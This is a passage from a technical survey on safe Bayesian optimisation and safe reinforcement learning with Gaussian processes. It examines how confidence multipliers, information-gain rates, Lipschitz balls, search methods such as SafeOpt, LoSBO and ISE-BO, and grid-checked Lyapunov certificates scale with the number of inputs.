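The same proof works with the determinant in place of γ_T. The square root of the sum of two squares is never larger than the sum of the two nonnegative terms, and is at most √2 times smaller. In the example, β falls from 6.26 to 4.43 and the lower bound at a gain of 2.2 rises to 0.48, but a gain of 2.4 still fails.

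### Information gain and its rate of growth

The maximum information gain is

γ_T = max ½ ln det(I + K/λ),

where the maximum runs over all choices of T inputs. For any particular set of inputs, the expression after "max" is the mutual information between the function's values there and the noisy measurements, provided that the function is a draw from the GP and the noise is Gaussian with variance λ. Two extreme cases show its range. If all 1,000 measurements are at the same input and λ = 1, the information is ½ ln(1 + 1,000) = 3.5. If they are so far apart that none bears on any other, it is 1,000 × ½ ln 2 = 347, the most that 1,000 measurements can give.

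How quickly γ_T grows depends on how smooth the kernel takes the function to be. The Matérn family of kernels has a smoothness parameter ν, and the squared exponential kernel is its limit for infinite ν. For ν = 2.5, a common choice that suits functions with about two derivatives, and inputs a distance r apart, the kernel is

k(r) = (1 + √5 r/ℓ + 5r²/3ℓ²) exp(−√5 r/ℓ).

Janz, Akhavan and Tsybakov (2026), in *Maximum effective dimension and information gain*, derive the growth rate by splitting the kernel in two. One part comes from a grid with about M points along each input, so its rank is about M^d. The other part is a remainder with variance at most ε_M² at every input. They prove that the effective rank of the kernel matrix for any T measurements is at most a constant times

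M^d + (T/λ) ε_M².

A finer grid shrinks the remainder but raises the number of grid points, M^d, which is how the dimension enters. For a Matérn kernel, ε_M falls like M^(−ν), so the two terms balance when M is (T/λ)^(1/(2ν+d)). The effective rank then grows like (T/λ)^(d/(2ν+d)), and integrating over λ gives the same rate for γ_T.

Researchers took sixteen years to establish this rate. Srinivas and colleagues, who introduced γ_T to this field in 2010, proved a bound with exponent d(d+1)/(2ν + d(d+1)). For ν = 2.5, d = 5 and T = 1,000, T raised to that exponent is 373, compared with 32 at the established rate. In *On Information Gain and Regret Bounds in Gaussian Process Bandits*, Vakili, Khezeli and Picheny (2020) proved a bound of T^(d/(2ν+d)) times a power of log T, which matches a known lower bound except for the logarithm. Their proof assumes that the kernel's eigenfunctions, the basic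 functions into which the kernel decomposes, share a common bound. Janz and colleagues report that nobody appears to have verified this for either kernel. Their own proof avoids the assumption and removes the logarithm, and they also prove a matching lower bound, so only the constant remains open.

For the squared exponential kernel, the classic rate is (log T)^(d+1). *Tighter Regret Lower Bound for Gaussian Process Bandits with Squared Exponential Kernel* (Iwazaki, 2026) divides this by (log log T)^d for any compact domain, and Janz and colleagues proved that the refined rate is exact up to a constant. Although the classic rate contains only logarithms, it becomes uninformative at realistic run lengths as d grows. With T = 1,000, it is 48 for one input, 330 for two and about 2,300 for three, compared with a ceiling of 347. The refinement divides the last figure by about 7, which brings it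 to 315, just below the ceiling.

γ_T grows more slowly for smoother kernels. Lee and Javidi (2025), in *Consequences of Kernel Regularity for Bandit Optimization*, derive bounds on γ_T from how fast a kernel's spectral density falls at high frequencies. If the density falls exponentially, the bound grows as (log T)^(d+1). If it is zero beyond some frequency, the bound grows as log T, and d affects only the constant. An engineer can therefore get a narrower confidence bound by assuming a smoother function, but the certificate then depends on that assumption. Additive kernels and the neural tangent kernel, both discussed later, have different rates.

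These rates cannot be used directly in a certificate because their constants are unspecified. A safe learner would instead compute the determinant, and the rates predict how large it will become.

### A thousand measurements in 1, 5, 10 and 40 dimensions

The width of the interval depends on β and on σ. Iwazaki (2025), in *Improved Regret Bounds for Gaussian Process Upper Confidence Bound in Bayesian Optimization*, restates a standard inequality: the sum of the standard deviations at the T queried inputs, each taken just before its measurement, is at most √(C T γ_T), where C depends only on λ. The average is thus at most about √(γ_T/T). If the learner always measures where σ is largest, no input has a larger σ than this average at the end of the run, because σ never rises as data arrive. For large γ_T, β is roughly √γ_T times a constant. The half-width of the interval is therefore roughly

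√γ_T · √(γ_T/T) = γ_T/√T.

Here are the values for a Matérn kernel with ν = 2.5, T = 1,000 and λ = 1, without constants and logarithms:

| Inputs d | Grid points per input, M | γ_T | γ_T/√T |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.2 | 3 | 0.1 |
| 5 | 2.0 | 32 | 1.0 |
| 10 | 1.6 | 100 | 3.2 |
| 40 | 1.2 | 464 | 14.7 |

With five inputs, the rough half-width has already reached the prior standard deviation of 1, so the theory no longer guarantees that 1,000 measurements have narrowed the bounds. More data would not help, because the exponent of T in γ_T/√T is (d − 2ν)/(2(2ν + d)), which is zero at d = 2ν and positive above that. With ten inputs, the rough half-width grows from 3.2 at 1,000 measurements to 10 at a million.

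These are upper bounds, so the actual intervals may be narrower, and a value above 1 means only that the theory gives no guarantee. The constants left out of the rate can make the bounds larger. A domain five length-scales wide along each of ten inputs has 1,024 corners, any two of them at least five length-scales apart, and at that distance the Matérn kernel is below 0.001. A thousand measurements at different corners are therefore practically independent, which makes γ_T about 347 rather than 100. The last row also exceeds the ceiling of 347, so a rate without constants is of little use at d = 40.

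While a learner's safe set is small, its measurements lie close together rather than at the corners, which keeps the determinant and β small. The determinant grows as the learner explores. A learner that always measures where σ is largest collects at least 63% of the worst case, γ_T (a known result restated in Iwazaki's 2025 paper). Measuring at the boundary of the safe set, as SafeOpt tends to, has a similar effect. The data-dependent formula therefore helps most when the learner stays where it is and certifies nothing new.

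### Sharper analyses: regret or safety?

Much of the recent work aims at lower regret. GP-UCB, the standard algorithm for this problem, always picks the input with the highest upper confidence bound. In *On the Sublinear Regret of GP-UCB*, Whitehouse, Ramdas and Wu (2023) rederived the determinant bound and let λ grow with the length of the run. λ need not equal the true noise variance, since the bound holds for any fixed value. In the example with five inputs, λ = 10 gives γ_T = √(1,000/10) = 10. The noise part of β is then about 1.4R, and it stays there in longer runs as long as λ grows as fast as γ_T. The average σ is about √(λγ_T/T) = 0.32, so the rough half-width falls from 1 to 0.32.

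This improvement applies to the confidence bound itself, so it also helps safety, but only late in a run. In the one-gain example, raising λ from 0.01 to 0.1 lowers β after the first trial from 6.26 to 3.92, but it also raises σ at a = 2.2 from 0.22 to 0.36. The lower bound there drops from 0.07 to −0.06, so the learner cannot move beyond its seed. To avoid this, the learner could compute intervals for several values of λ, give each a share of δ, and use the tightest.

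Iwazaki's 2025 result improves only the regret bound. The paper proves that GP-UCB's queries cluster around the maximum, so they carry far less information than γ_T. For a squared exponential kernel, regret then grows like √T log T with no d in the exponent, though d still affects the constants. For Matérn kernels, the theorem requires 2ν + d ≤ ν², which for ν = 2.5 allows only one input dimension. The function must be a random draw from the GP prior. Under that assumption, the confidence multiplier contains no γ_T and grows roughly like √(d log T), and Iwazaki leaves it unchanged. A safe learner needs narrow intervals at the edge of its safe set, and measurements clustered around the maximum do little to narrow those.

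Non-adaptive sampling narrows the bounds further. If the inputs within a batch do not depend on the scores, the multiplier does not need γ_T, and the rough half-width becomes √(γ_T/T). The batch algorithm of Vakili, Scarlett and their co-authors, described in the previous section, works this way. No algorithm can improve on this order in the worst case. For Matérn kernels, Lee and Javidi cite a lower bound on regret of order T^((ν+d)/(2ν+d)), which is an average shortfall of T^(−ν/(2ν+d)) per trial and equals √(γ_T/T). This lower bound also applies to safe learners, since the function might be safe everywhere.

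| Inputs d | Rough half-width, λ tuned to T | Rough half-width, non-adaptive batches | Data needed to halve the last figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.08 | 0.06 | 5 times as much |
| 5 | 0.32 | 0.18 | 16 times |
| 10 | 0.50 | 0.32 | 64 times |
| 40 | 0.82 | 0.68 | 262,144 times |

The squared exponential kernel has a similar limit. Iwazaki (2026) proves that, on the surface of a sphere, any algorithm needs on the order of ε⁻² (ln(1/ε))^d (ln ln(1/ε))^(−d) trials to find an input within ε of the best. Better confidence bounds can therefore bring learners closer to these limits, but lowering the limits requires stronger assumptions about the function.

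### Length-scales that grow with the dimension

The length-scale assumption is the easiest to strengthen. Two random points in a unit cube are typically √(d/6) apart, so with a fixed length-scale, function values at different points become nearly uncorrelated as d grows. For a squared exponential kernel with ℓ = 0.5, the kernel value at that distance is 0.72 in one dimension, 0.04 in ten and about 0.000002 in forty. If ℓ is 0.5√d instead, the kernel value is 0.72 in every dimension. Each side of the domain also spans fewer length-scales, which lowers γ_T.

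In *Vanilla Bayesian Optimization Performs Great in High Dimensions*, Hvarfner, Hellsten and Nardi (2024) tested this idea on Bayesian optimisation, the GP-guided search for a maximum, without a safety limit. They gave the length-scales a prior whose centre grows with √d. With this change alone, the ordinary method matched or beat specialised ones on benchmarks with hundreds of inputs, although people had long thought that Bayesian optimisation fails beyond about twenty.

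Researchers still disagree about why high-dimensional Bayesian optimization works. *We Still Don't Understand High-Dimensional Bayesian Optimization* (Doumont et al., AISTATS 2026) reports that a GP with a linear kernel, applied after a geometric transformation of the inputs, matched the best methods on problems with 60 to 6,000 inputs. A linear model is unlikely to describe those functions accurately, so good search results are weak evidence that a kernel fits the function or that the GP's confidence intervals contain it.

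If an optimiser's length-scale is too long, its confidence intervals are too narrow, and it may spend trials in the wrong region. Each disappointing score then corrects the mean, so the error only wastes some trials. A safe learner, however, uses the lower bound at an untried input to decide whether the trial may go ahead. If that bound is wrong, the measurement that corrects it comes from a crash.

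In the one-gain example, the safe set depends heavily on the length-scale. With ℓ = 2 instead of 1 and everything else the same, including β = 2, the first certificate reaches 1.2 to each side of the seed instead of 0.6. The safe set then runs from 1.0, the lowest gain the learner can choose, to 3.2, still based on one score at a = 2.0. A safe learner also has trouble detecting that its length-scale is too long, because it can fit the length-scale only to data from inside its safe set, and a function that is flat there may drop sharply outside.

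A larger B cannot always repair the error. Fiedler and colleagues warn that a function may lie in the RKHS of one squared exponential kernel but outside that of another with a different length-scale. The RKHS norm of a stationary kernel weights each frequency of the function by the inverse of the spectral density, and a calculation with this formula shows how narrow the margin is. Take a single bump of the squared exponential shape with length-scale ℓ. Its squared norm under a kernel with length-scale ℓ′ is

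(ℓ² / (ℓ′ √(2ℓ² − ℓ′²)))^d.

This is 1 when ℓ′ = ℓ and becomes infinite when ℓ′ reaches √2 ℓ, so no finite B is valid for ℓ′ ≥ √2 ℓ. If the right length-scale does not grow with d, multiplying it by √d already breaks the certificate at d = 2.

Choosing a shorter length-scale is safe, but it loosens the bound B. If B is valid for length-scale ℓ′, then (ℓ′/ℓ)^(d/2) B is valid for any shorter ℓ. Halving the length-scale thus multiplies B by 1.4 for one input, by 32 for ten and by about a million for forty. An engineer who is unsure of the length-scale can therefore err on the short side when there are few inputs, but with forty the learner would never explore beyond its seed set.

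### Fixed multipliers in place of valid ones

Fiedler and colleagues list implementations that don't use a valid multiplier, including papers that set β to 2, 3 or 4. They then measure how β = 2 affects safety in a setting with one input, where the problem should be mildest.

They first tested the bound alone. They drew 100 random functions with RKHS norm 10 on the interval from −2 to 2, using a squared exponential kernel with a length-scale of about 0.14. For each function they generated 10,000 data sets of 100 noisy measurements taken between 0 and 1, fitted a GP with the correct kernel, and checked whether the function stayed within two standard deviations of the mean everywhere. On average, it left the band in 2,727 of the 10,000 data sets. The standard deviation across functions was 3,882, so the failure rate depends heavily on the function. The check also covered regions without data,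 where a function of norm 10 can easily exceed 2.

A function outside its confidence band does not necessarily cause an unsafe trial, so they also ran SafeOpt 10,000 times on one such function, from random safe starting points.

| Multiplier | Runs with an unsafe trial, out of 10,000 |
|---|---|
| β = 2 | 2,862 |
| Valid formula, true norm, δ = 0.01 | 0 |
| Valid formula, norm wrongly set to 2.5, δ = 0.01 | 1,338 |

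Fiedler and colleagues named the version with the valid formula Real-β-SafeOpt. Its guarantee allowed about 100 failures and none occurred, so the bound was loose even with the exact norm. When they understated the norm, the failure rate was 13 times the permitted rate, even though the formula was correct. The experiment covers a single function and does not compare how well the versions explore. Fiedler and colleagues consider such a comparison meaningless because an engineer who tunes β by trial and error has already accepted unsafe trials.

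A constant β is likely to fall further short of the valid value as d grows. For the thousand corner measurements in ten dimensions, with λ = R² = 1 and δ = 0.05, the noise part of the valid β is 26. Even a much smaller valid β may keep the learner from expanding beyond its initial safe set, which explains why constants are appealing.

Fiedler and colleagues also proposed Lipschitz-only safe Bayesian optimisation (LoSBO), whose safety test does not use β. After observing a score y at input x, it certifies x′ if y − E − L·|x − x′| ≥ h, where E is a hard limit on the noise and L is the Lipschitz constant. If E and L are correct, every trial is safe, and β affects only which certified input is tried next. Their LoS-GP-UCB extends this approach to a moderate number of input dimensions.

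Fixed multipliers are still in use. In *Safe Stochastic Explorer*, Shinde, Hirsch and colleagues (2026) study robots whose actions have random outcomes, such as a rover that skids on sand. A GP learns how dangerous each state is, and the robot moves only if it judges the destination, and anywhere it might skid to instead, to be safe. They write that a properly scheduled β gives the guarantee, but that a fixed β "of sufficient magnitude" maintains safety in practice. They base this on earlier experiments in which some constant worked, but those results don't determine which constant will work on a new problem. Their version for continuous states also checks the GP's bound directly, without a Lipschitz constant. They note that this requires extra care with the kernel's parameters, so that distant, unexplored states count as unsafe. The robot's safety then depends on a multiplier and a length-scale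 that it cannot test without risking unsafe states.

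## Why certified safe sets stay small and how to search them without a grid

When a system has many inputs, each measurement certifies only a tiny part of the domain, even if the confidence bounds are valid. SafeOpt also chooses its next query from a finite grid, which quickly becomes too large to store as inputs are added. Searching without a grid avoids the storage problem, but each measurement still certifies just as little.

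### How far one measurement certifies

Suppose a trial at x is safe, with a margin of f(x) − h above the threshold h. By the Lipschitz rule, f(x′) is at least f(x) − L·|x − x′|, so the trial certifies a ball of radius (f(x) − h)/L around x as safe. Working algorithms certify less because they don't know f(x). SafeOpt uses the lower confidence bound instead. LoSBO, the Lipschitz-only method from the previous section, uses the score minus the noise limit E, so its radius is up to 2E/L smaller than the ideal one.

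If the cruise control overshoots by 3 km/h in a test drive, the margin to the 5 km/h limit is 2 km/h. If each gain runs from 0 to 1 and the overshoot changes by at most 8 km/h per unit of distance between gain settings, we can certify every setting within 2/8 = 0.25 of the tested one as safe.

With two gains, a disc of radius 0.25 in the middle of the domain covers about 20% of it. With d inputs, a ball of the same radius covers a share v_d · 0.25^d of the unit cube, where v_d is the volume of the d-dimensional unit ball.

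| Inputs d | Share of the cube in one ball | Fewest trials to certify half the cube | Fewest trials to certify a corner, starting at the centre |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 20% | 3 | 3 |
| 3 | 6.5% | 8 | 4 |
| 5 | 0.5% | 98 | 5 |
| 10 | 2 × 10⁻⁶ | about 206,000 | 7 |
| 20 | 2 × 10⁻¹⁴ | about 2 × 10¹³ | 9 |

The table assumes that every trial has the same margin and certifies a single ball, as in LoSBO. The number of trials needed to certify a large part of the domain grows exponentially with d, while the number needed to cross the domain grows only like √d. A learner with ten inputs could therefore reach a distant optimum in a few trials if it knew the direction, but mapping the whole safe region would take far too many.

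The fixed radius of 0.25 is too optimistic in higher dimensions. If the overshoot can change at a rate of 8 along each gain separately, its slope along a diagonal can reach 8√d, so L must be at least that large. With ten inputs, the radius drops to 0.08 and the share to 2 × 10⁻¹¹. The argument works for any measure of distance, so an engineer who knows that some inputs matter less can stretch the ball along them.

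SafeOpt without a Lipschitz constant has the same problem. In the one-gain example, the first trial with β = 2 certifies gains up to 0.66 length-scales away. If the kernel depends only on distance, the reach is the same in every direction, however many inputs there are. In a domain with ten inputs, each five length-scales wide, the certified ball covers 4 × 10⁻⁹ of the volume. The valid multiplier of 6.26 cuts the reach to 0.21 length-scales, about a third as far, and the volume by a factor of about 80,000.

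The reach also shrinks near the edge of the truly safe region, where the margin is zero. Suppose f falls towards the edge at half the maximum rate L. A trial on the boundary of the current ball then has half the previous trial's margin, so its own ball has half the radius. After seven such steps, less than 1% of the original margin remains, and the learner never reaches the edge. Noise stops it earlier, because LoSBO may certify nothing new once the margin is below 2E. Exploration theorems therefore guarantee exploration only of the region that a learner can reach when it knows f up to some accuracy ε.

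The learner often fails to take even its first step. Fiedler and colleagues ran SafeOpt with valid confidence bounds 10,000 times on each of 100 functions of one input. With the exact norm bound, B = 10, 30% of the runs never got started. With B = 20, which is still a valid bound, 68% never did. LoSBO, which was given L and the noise limit, failed to start in 0.02% of its runs. Neither method made an unsafe query in these runs. Overstating B as a precaution can therefore prevent any exploration, even with a single input.

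### The cost of a candidate grid

SafeOpt computes its safe set and picks its next query by going through a finite list of candidates. For continuous inputs, this list is usually an evenly spaced grid. With 20 values per input, the grid has 8,000 points for three inputs, 64 million for six and about 10¹³ for ten.

Choosing a query takes A·T² operations for A candidates and T measurements. After 100 measurements, a processor that does 10¹¹ operations a second needs about a millisecond with three inputs, 6 seconds with six and 12 days with ten. With ten inputs, the lower bounds alone would take up 80 TB. Finding the expanders takes even more computation, because SafeOpt has to compare safe points with points outside the safe set. If half of the six-input grid is safe, there are up to 10¹⁵ pairs to check. Fiedler and colleagues consider such algorithms impractical for more than three inputs.

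A coarser grid saves computation but can stop exploration altogether. With four values per input, neighbouring points are a third of the domain's width apart, so a ball of radius 0.25 around the seed contains no other grid point. The safe set then never grows, even if the true safe region is large. With ten inputs, this grid already has about a million points. Five values per input give 9.8 million points with a spacing of exactly 0.25, but any allowance for noise shrinks the ball, so it again contains only the seed.

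Fine grids have the same defect near the edge of the safe region. Twenty values per input give a spacing of 0.053, so the Lipschitz rule cannot certify a new point from one whose margin is below 0.053L. If every path to a better region crosses points with smaller margins, the learner stops there, even though a shorter step would have been safe.

### Swarms and balls in place of the grid

The formulas for μ(x) and σ(x) apply at any input, on a grid or off it. Fiedler and colleagues point out that the learner is safe as long as it only queries inputs from the certified set, no matter how it searches that set. A poor search can miss a good query without compromising safety. However, the proof that the learner eventually explores everything it can reach assumes that the search finds the right query each time, usually on a finite domain.

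In 2017, Duivenvoorden, Berkenkamp and colleagues replaced SafeOpt's grid with particle swarms. A particle swarm is a set of candidate points that move through the continuous domain, each drawn towards the best positions found so far. The amount of computation depends on the number of particles and steps, which the user chooses. According to Fiedler and colleagues, however, the method has only heuristic safety guarantees. It also does not guarantee full exploration, because a swarm evaluates only some of the inputs and can miss an expander.

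LoS-GP-UCB extends LoSBO to more inputs and keeps its full safety proof. Its safe set is the union of the balls that LoSBO would certify, and the algorithm only has to store their centres and radii. To choose the next query, it maximises the upper confidence bound μ(x) + βσ(x) inside each ball separately, using a gradient method from several starting points, and takes the best result. The searches are independent, so they can run in parallel. With 100 trials there are at most about 100 balls, whatever the input dimension.

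As in LoSBO, β has no effect on safety, so the engineer can tune it during the run to improve the search. Near the threshold h, noise can push the score of a safe trial below h, and the operator may stop the machine because of an apparent violation. Fiedler and colleagues suggest doubling E to avoid such false alarms, though this makes the balls smaller.

Nobody has proved that LoS-GP-UCB explores the whole reachable safe set, and it probably sometimes won't. It queries the certified input with the highest upper bound. If the safe set contains a hill whose top is well above the upper bounds at the boundary, the learner stays on that hill, even if a higher one lies just beyond a safe valley. Sui and colleagues described this weakness in 2015 for a safe version of GP-UCB. Fiedler and colleagues found that it did little harm in their tests on 100 functions of one input, where LoS-GP-UCB did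 slightly worse than LoSBO but better than SafeOpt with valid bounds. They suspect that β = 2 helped, because it was too small to be valid for functions of norm 10 and led to bolder choices.

Their largest test function had ten inputs, f(x) = exp(−4|x|²), a single hill with its peak at the origin. The learner had 100 trials and started at a random point where f is 0.4, which is 0.48 from the peak. The slope of this function never exceeds 1.72. With a threshold of 0.2 and a noise limit of 0.01, the first trial would certify a ball of radius 0.11. If the learner moves straight towards the peak, the next two balls would have radii of about 0.22 and 0.41, and the last contains the peak, so three well-aimed trials are enough. Eleven well-spaced measurements around the starting point would show which direction is uphill.

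The safe region around this hill is a ball, and the margin grows all the way to the top. The function therefore tests whether the search works with ten inputs, but not how well the method handles narrow safe passages or several hills. The researchers also calculated L from the test function, which an engineer cannot do for an unknown machine.

Because of the same shortcut, LoS-GP-UCB has no exploration guarantee. With ten inputs, such a guarantee would be of little use, because any learner that relies on L alone needs 200,000 trials to certify half of the domain, even under the favourable assumptions of the table above. The missing guarantee matters more with two or three inputs, where 100 trials can cover the domain.

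### Measuring where the answer about safety changes most

*Information-Theoretic Safe Bayesian Optimization* (Bottero, Luis and colleagues, 2024; journal version 2026) presents a method for searching a continuous domain without a Lipschitz constant. The learner measures the input expected to give the most information about whether other inputs are safe.

Let s be the unknown safety function, with s(z) ≥ 0 for safe inputs z. Given the data, the GP assigns a probability to the event that z is safe. The entropy of this yes-or-no question measures how open it is. It is ln 2 = 0.69 when both answers are equally likely and falls to zero when the answer is certain. Bottero and colleagues approximate it by

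H(z) ≈ ln 2 · exp(−μ(z)² / (π ln 2 · σ²(z))).

The value of measuring at x for the question about z is H(z) minus the entropy the learner expects to remain afterward. Under the approximation, this expectation has an exact formula, so the learner does not need to simulate possible scores. It rates each certified x by its largest value over all z in the domain and prefers the x with the highest rating.

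In the one-gain example, after the first trial at a = 2.0, the learner can measure there again or at 2.6, near the edge of the safe set. For the gain 3.2, the entropy is 0.51. A measurement at 2.6 would reduce it to 0.25 in expectation, a reduction of 0.26. Repeating the trial at 2.0 would reduce the entropy by less than 0.001 for any z. The rule therefore moves to the edge of the safe set without the set of expanders that SafeOpt needs to do so.

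This rule only explores, so to find the best safe input as well, Bottero and colleagues combine it with max-value entropy search, which scores a measurement by how much it is likely to reveal about the maximum value. Both rules score inputs in the same unit, so the learner picks the certified input with the highest score from either rule. The combined algorithm is called ISE-BO. *Information-Theoretic Safe Exploration with Gaussian Processes* (Bottero, Luis and colleagues, 2022) introduced the exploration rule on its own.

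The safety proof also holds in the continuous domain. With a valid multiplier, all queries are jointly safe with probability at least 1 − δ if a single function combining the objective and the safety function has a known RKHS norm bound. As with SafeOpt, this guarantee does not hold if β is constant.

Their exploration theorem still needs a finite domain. It states that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the learner certifies the whole reachable safe set within N_S · N_ε trials. N_S is the number of truly safe points in the domain, and N_ε is the number of trials sufficient to bring the half-width of the confidence interval below ε throughout a safe set that has stopped growing. Each growth step adds at least one point, so the set can grow at most N_S times, and the learner may need up to N_ε trials between growth steps.

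On a continuous domain, N_S is infinite and the theorem gives no guarantee. With a grid of 20 values per input over ten inputs, N_S is about 10¹² if a tenth of the grid points are safe. The algorithm no longer uses a grid, but the proof still relies on one. The algorithm may need far fewer trials than the bound, since one measurement usually certifies many grid points.

The search also becomes harder as d grows. The learner has to optimise over x and z together, so with ten inputs it searches over 20 variables and faces many local optima. A poor local optimum still gives a certified query but may slow the growth of the safe set, and the theorem assumes the learner finds the true maximum. For more than a few inputs, Bottero and colleagues therefore search along a random line through the domain at each step, a method with its own guarantees and limits.

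### What the tests of ISE-BO show

On 50 random functions of two inputs, ISE-BO did about as well as SafeOpt. In a test on a function of one input, the learner had to cross a stretch where the function came close to the threshold to reach the best safe input. SafeOpt took longer to cross it when its Lipschitz constant was too high or too low, a problem ISE-BO avoids because it doesn't use one. In another test, the learner tuned two gains that balanced a simulated pendulum, with a limit of 0.5 radians per second on its speed. The exploration rule eventually certified the full set of safe gains.

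Bottero and colleagues used the random lines in their largest tests, which had four and six inputs. The function had two equally high peaks on opposite sides of the seed, and measurements were noisier on one side. Averaged over 30 runs, ISE-BO came closer to the best safe value than SafeOpt-like methods did with the same number of trials. This was mainly because ISE-BO takes the noise into account and measures on the quieter side, while the others sampled both sides about equally often and stayed near the seed. The result is therefore weak evidence of how the method would compare on a function with six inputs and uniform noise.

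Bottero and colleagues also ran max-value entropy search on its own, restricted to the certified set. It performed about as well as ISE-BO when the objective was also the safety function, because the edge of the safe set was then often a promising place to look for the maximum. When the two functions were independent, it did very badly, because searching for the maximum no longer led it to sample near the edge. LoS-GP-UCB also applies an ordinary search rule inside a certified set, and Fiedler and colleagues tested it only on functions that were both objective and safety function. A robot usually has limits on speed, force or tilt that are separate from its objective, so LoS-GP-UCB would probably need an extra rule that expands the safe set.

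Some methods expand the safe set only in a useful direction instead of exploring everything. Bottero and colleagues describe one by Chan, Paulson and Mesbah (2023). It looks for the most promising input anywhere in the domain, finds the nearest point on the boundary of the safe set, and then measures the most uncertain safe input near that point. This suits problems with many input dimensions, where the learner can cross the domain in a few trials but would need too many to cover it. If the promising input is unsafe or out of reach, the learner has to choose another and may have wasted the trials it spent heading there.

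### Backup controllers and GoSafeOpt

The methods described so far stay within the region that certified steps connect to the seed. When tuning a controller, a learner can also use information from within each trial, because a trial is a motion that lasts for some time. The learner can watch the state and switch to a known safe controller if the motion starts to go wrong. An untested setting then need not lead to a crash, and the learner could discover a separate safe region beyond a band of unsafe settings.

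Baumann, Marco and colleagues used a backup controller in GoSafe (2021). Sukhija, Turchetta and colleagues followed with GoSafeOpt (2022), which Fiedler and colleagues describe as a variant for high-dimensional dynamical problems. A safety proof for this kind of learning must cover the handover to the backup controller as well as the parameters. The backup controller must be able to recover from every state in which it might take over, including those the system passes through while the learner is still deciding. The number of state variables therefore matters again, even if the learner tunes only a few gains.

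The GoSafeOpt implementation that Fiedler and colleagues cite used a constant multiplier, β = 4, so its runs have no joint guarantee.

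## Checking Lyapunov certificates on a grid and by other means

A Lyapunov certificate holds only if V, the energy-like function, falls at every state of a region except the target. The region contains infinitely many states, and a computer can test only finitely many one by one. The learner in *Safe Model-based Reinforcement Learning with Stability Guarantees* (Berkenkamp, Schoellig and colleagues, 2017) tests only the points of a grid, but it requires V to fall at each point by a margin that covers the states in between.

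### The margin between grid points

Let τ be the greatest distance from any state to its nearest grid point, measured as the sum of the absolute differences in the state variables. If V has Lipschitz constant L_V, then its values at any state x and the nearest grid point x′ differ by at most L_V·τ. If the controller has constant L_π, the controls at x and x′ differ by at most L_π·τ, so the two state–control pairs are at most (1 + L_π)τ apart. If the dynamics have constant L_f, the next states are at most L_f(1 + L_π)τ apart, and the values of V there differ by at most L_V L_f(1 + L_π)τ.

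The change in V over one step therefore differs between x and x′ by at most L_Δv·τ, where

L_Δv = L_V L_f (L_π + 1) + L_V.

If V falls by more than L_Δv·τ at x′, it must also fall at x. Without the margin, V could fall at two neighbouring grid points and rise at a state between them. Strictly, the check must also include any grid point just outside the region that is the nearest one to some state inside. The theorem's wording omits this requirement.

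A learner with a GP model doesn't know the next state exactly. Berkenkamp and colleagues replace V at the next state by an upper bound, so that the test at each grid point becomes

V(μ(x)) + L_V β σ(x) < V(x) − L_Δv τ.

Here μ(x) is the predicted next state under the controller, and σ(x) is the sum of the GP's standard deviations over all state variables. If the confidence bounds are valid, then with probability at least 1 − δ the certified region lies inside the true region of attraction after every update in the run.

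### Why the grid must become finer near the target

The upright pendulum from the first section shows how small τ has to be. Its controller is u = −2θ − 2ω, its Lyapunov function is V = 3θ² + 2θω + ω², and the certified region is V ≤ 0.0625. Suppose each step lasts 0.1 time units and adds 0.1 times the current rate of change to the state. Inside the region, L_V is 0.87, L_f is 1.1 and L_π is 2, so L_Δv is 3.7.

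When the pendulum is at rest at the edge of the region, tilted by about 8 degrees, V falls by 0.0040 in one step. The margin must be smaller than this decrease, so τ must be below 0.0011. With a spacing of 0.001, the region contains about 140,000 grid points, even though the system has only two state variables and the region is small.

Even this grid fails closer to the target. V falls by roughly 0.18 times the squared distance from the target, while the margin stays at 0.0037, so every state within a distance of 0.13 fails the test. Certifying states half as far away would require a quarter of the τ. No τ is fine enough for all states, because the change in V is zero at the target. Within a distance τ of the target, V can fall by at most L_Δv·τ, and the test requires a larger fall.

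Local Lipschitz constants help because V is flatter near the target, so the margin and the τ that the test needs both shrink in proportion to the distance from it. Berkenkamp and colleagues used local constants for V in their experiments. The grid would still need infinitely many points to reach the target, so they assume an initial controller known to stabilise the system in a small region, and they exempt its state–control pairs from the margin. An engineer has to establish the innermost part of the certificate in another way, for example with a linear model of the motion near the target.

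The formula for L_Δv also overestimates the constant. It adds the largest possible change in V at the current state to the largest possible change at the next one, but over a short time step the two states are close together, so these changes nearly cancel. Calculating the constant directly for the pendulum gives about 0.11 instead of 3.7. This is 35 times smaller, so the grid would need about 1,200 times fewer points. However, the direct calculation requires knowing the dynamics, while the formula needs only three constants.

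### Two, four and twelve state variables

A pendulum has two state variables, a cart-pole (a cart that balances a pole) has four, and a quadrotor has twelve. The table below assumes 100 grid values per variable, 100 measurements and a processor that does 10¹¹ operations a second. With 100 measurements, computing the GP's standard deviation at one grid point takes about 10,000 operations if all state variables share one kernel.

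| System | State variables | Grid points | Time for one check | Increase in grid points if L_Δv doubles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 2 | 10⁴ | 1 millisecond | 4 times |
| Cart-pole | 4 | 10⁸ | 10 seconds | 16 times |
| Quadrotor | 12 | 10²⁴ | 3 billion years | 4,096 times |

If L_Δv doubles, τ must be halved to keep the same margin, so every axis needs twice as many grid values. A more aggressive controller has a larger L_π and therefore needs a finer grid. The grid must also be finer when there are more state variables, because distance is measured in the 1-norm. In a grid with spacing s, the centre of a cell is d·s/2 from the nearest grid point, where d is here the number of state variables. For the same τ, twelve variables need one sixth of the spacing that two variables need.

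Berkenkamp and colleagues tested their method on a simulated pendulum with two state variables and one torque. The learner started from a linear model whose mass was too low and which had no friction. It improved a neural network controller with two hidden layers of 32 units. After 50 measurements the certified region had grown considerably, and the pendulum never fell. They fixed β at 2, so the run had no joint guarantee.

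In their exploration theorem, as in the one for ISE-BO, the number of measurements grows with the number of grid points the learner can safely visit. A finer grid therefore weakens the exploration guarantee and makes the check take longer.

### Adaptive grids and the Lyapunov neural network

Berkenkamp and colleagues suggest an adaptive grid for larger systems. The method starts with coarse cells, tests each with a margin matched to its size, and splits only those that fail. Suppose a cell passes when its width is at most a tenth of its distance from the target, and the engineer wants to certify states at distances from 0.1 to 1. A uniform grid needs cells of width 0.01 everywhere, or 200 per axis. An adaptive grid can use cells of width 0.05 at distances from 0.5 to 1, then halve the width each time the distance halves. This takes four rings with at most 40 cells per axis each.

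Refinement reduces the number of cells by a factor of about 6 with two state variables and 60 million with twelve. But with twelve variables, each ring still has up to 40¹² cells, or about 2 × 10¹⁹. Refinement removes the extra cells needed near the target, while the number of remaining cells still grows exponentially with the number of variables.

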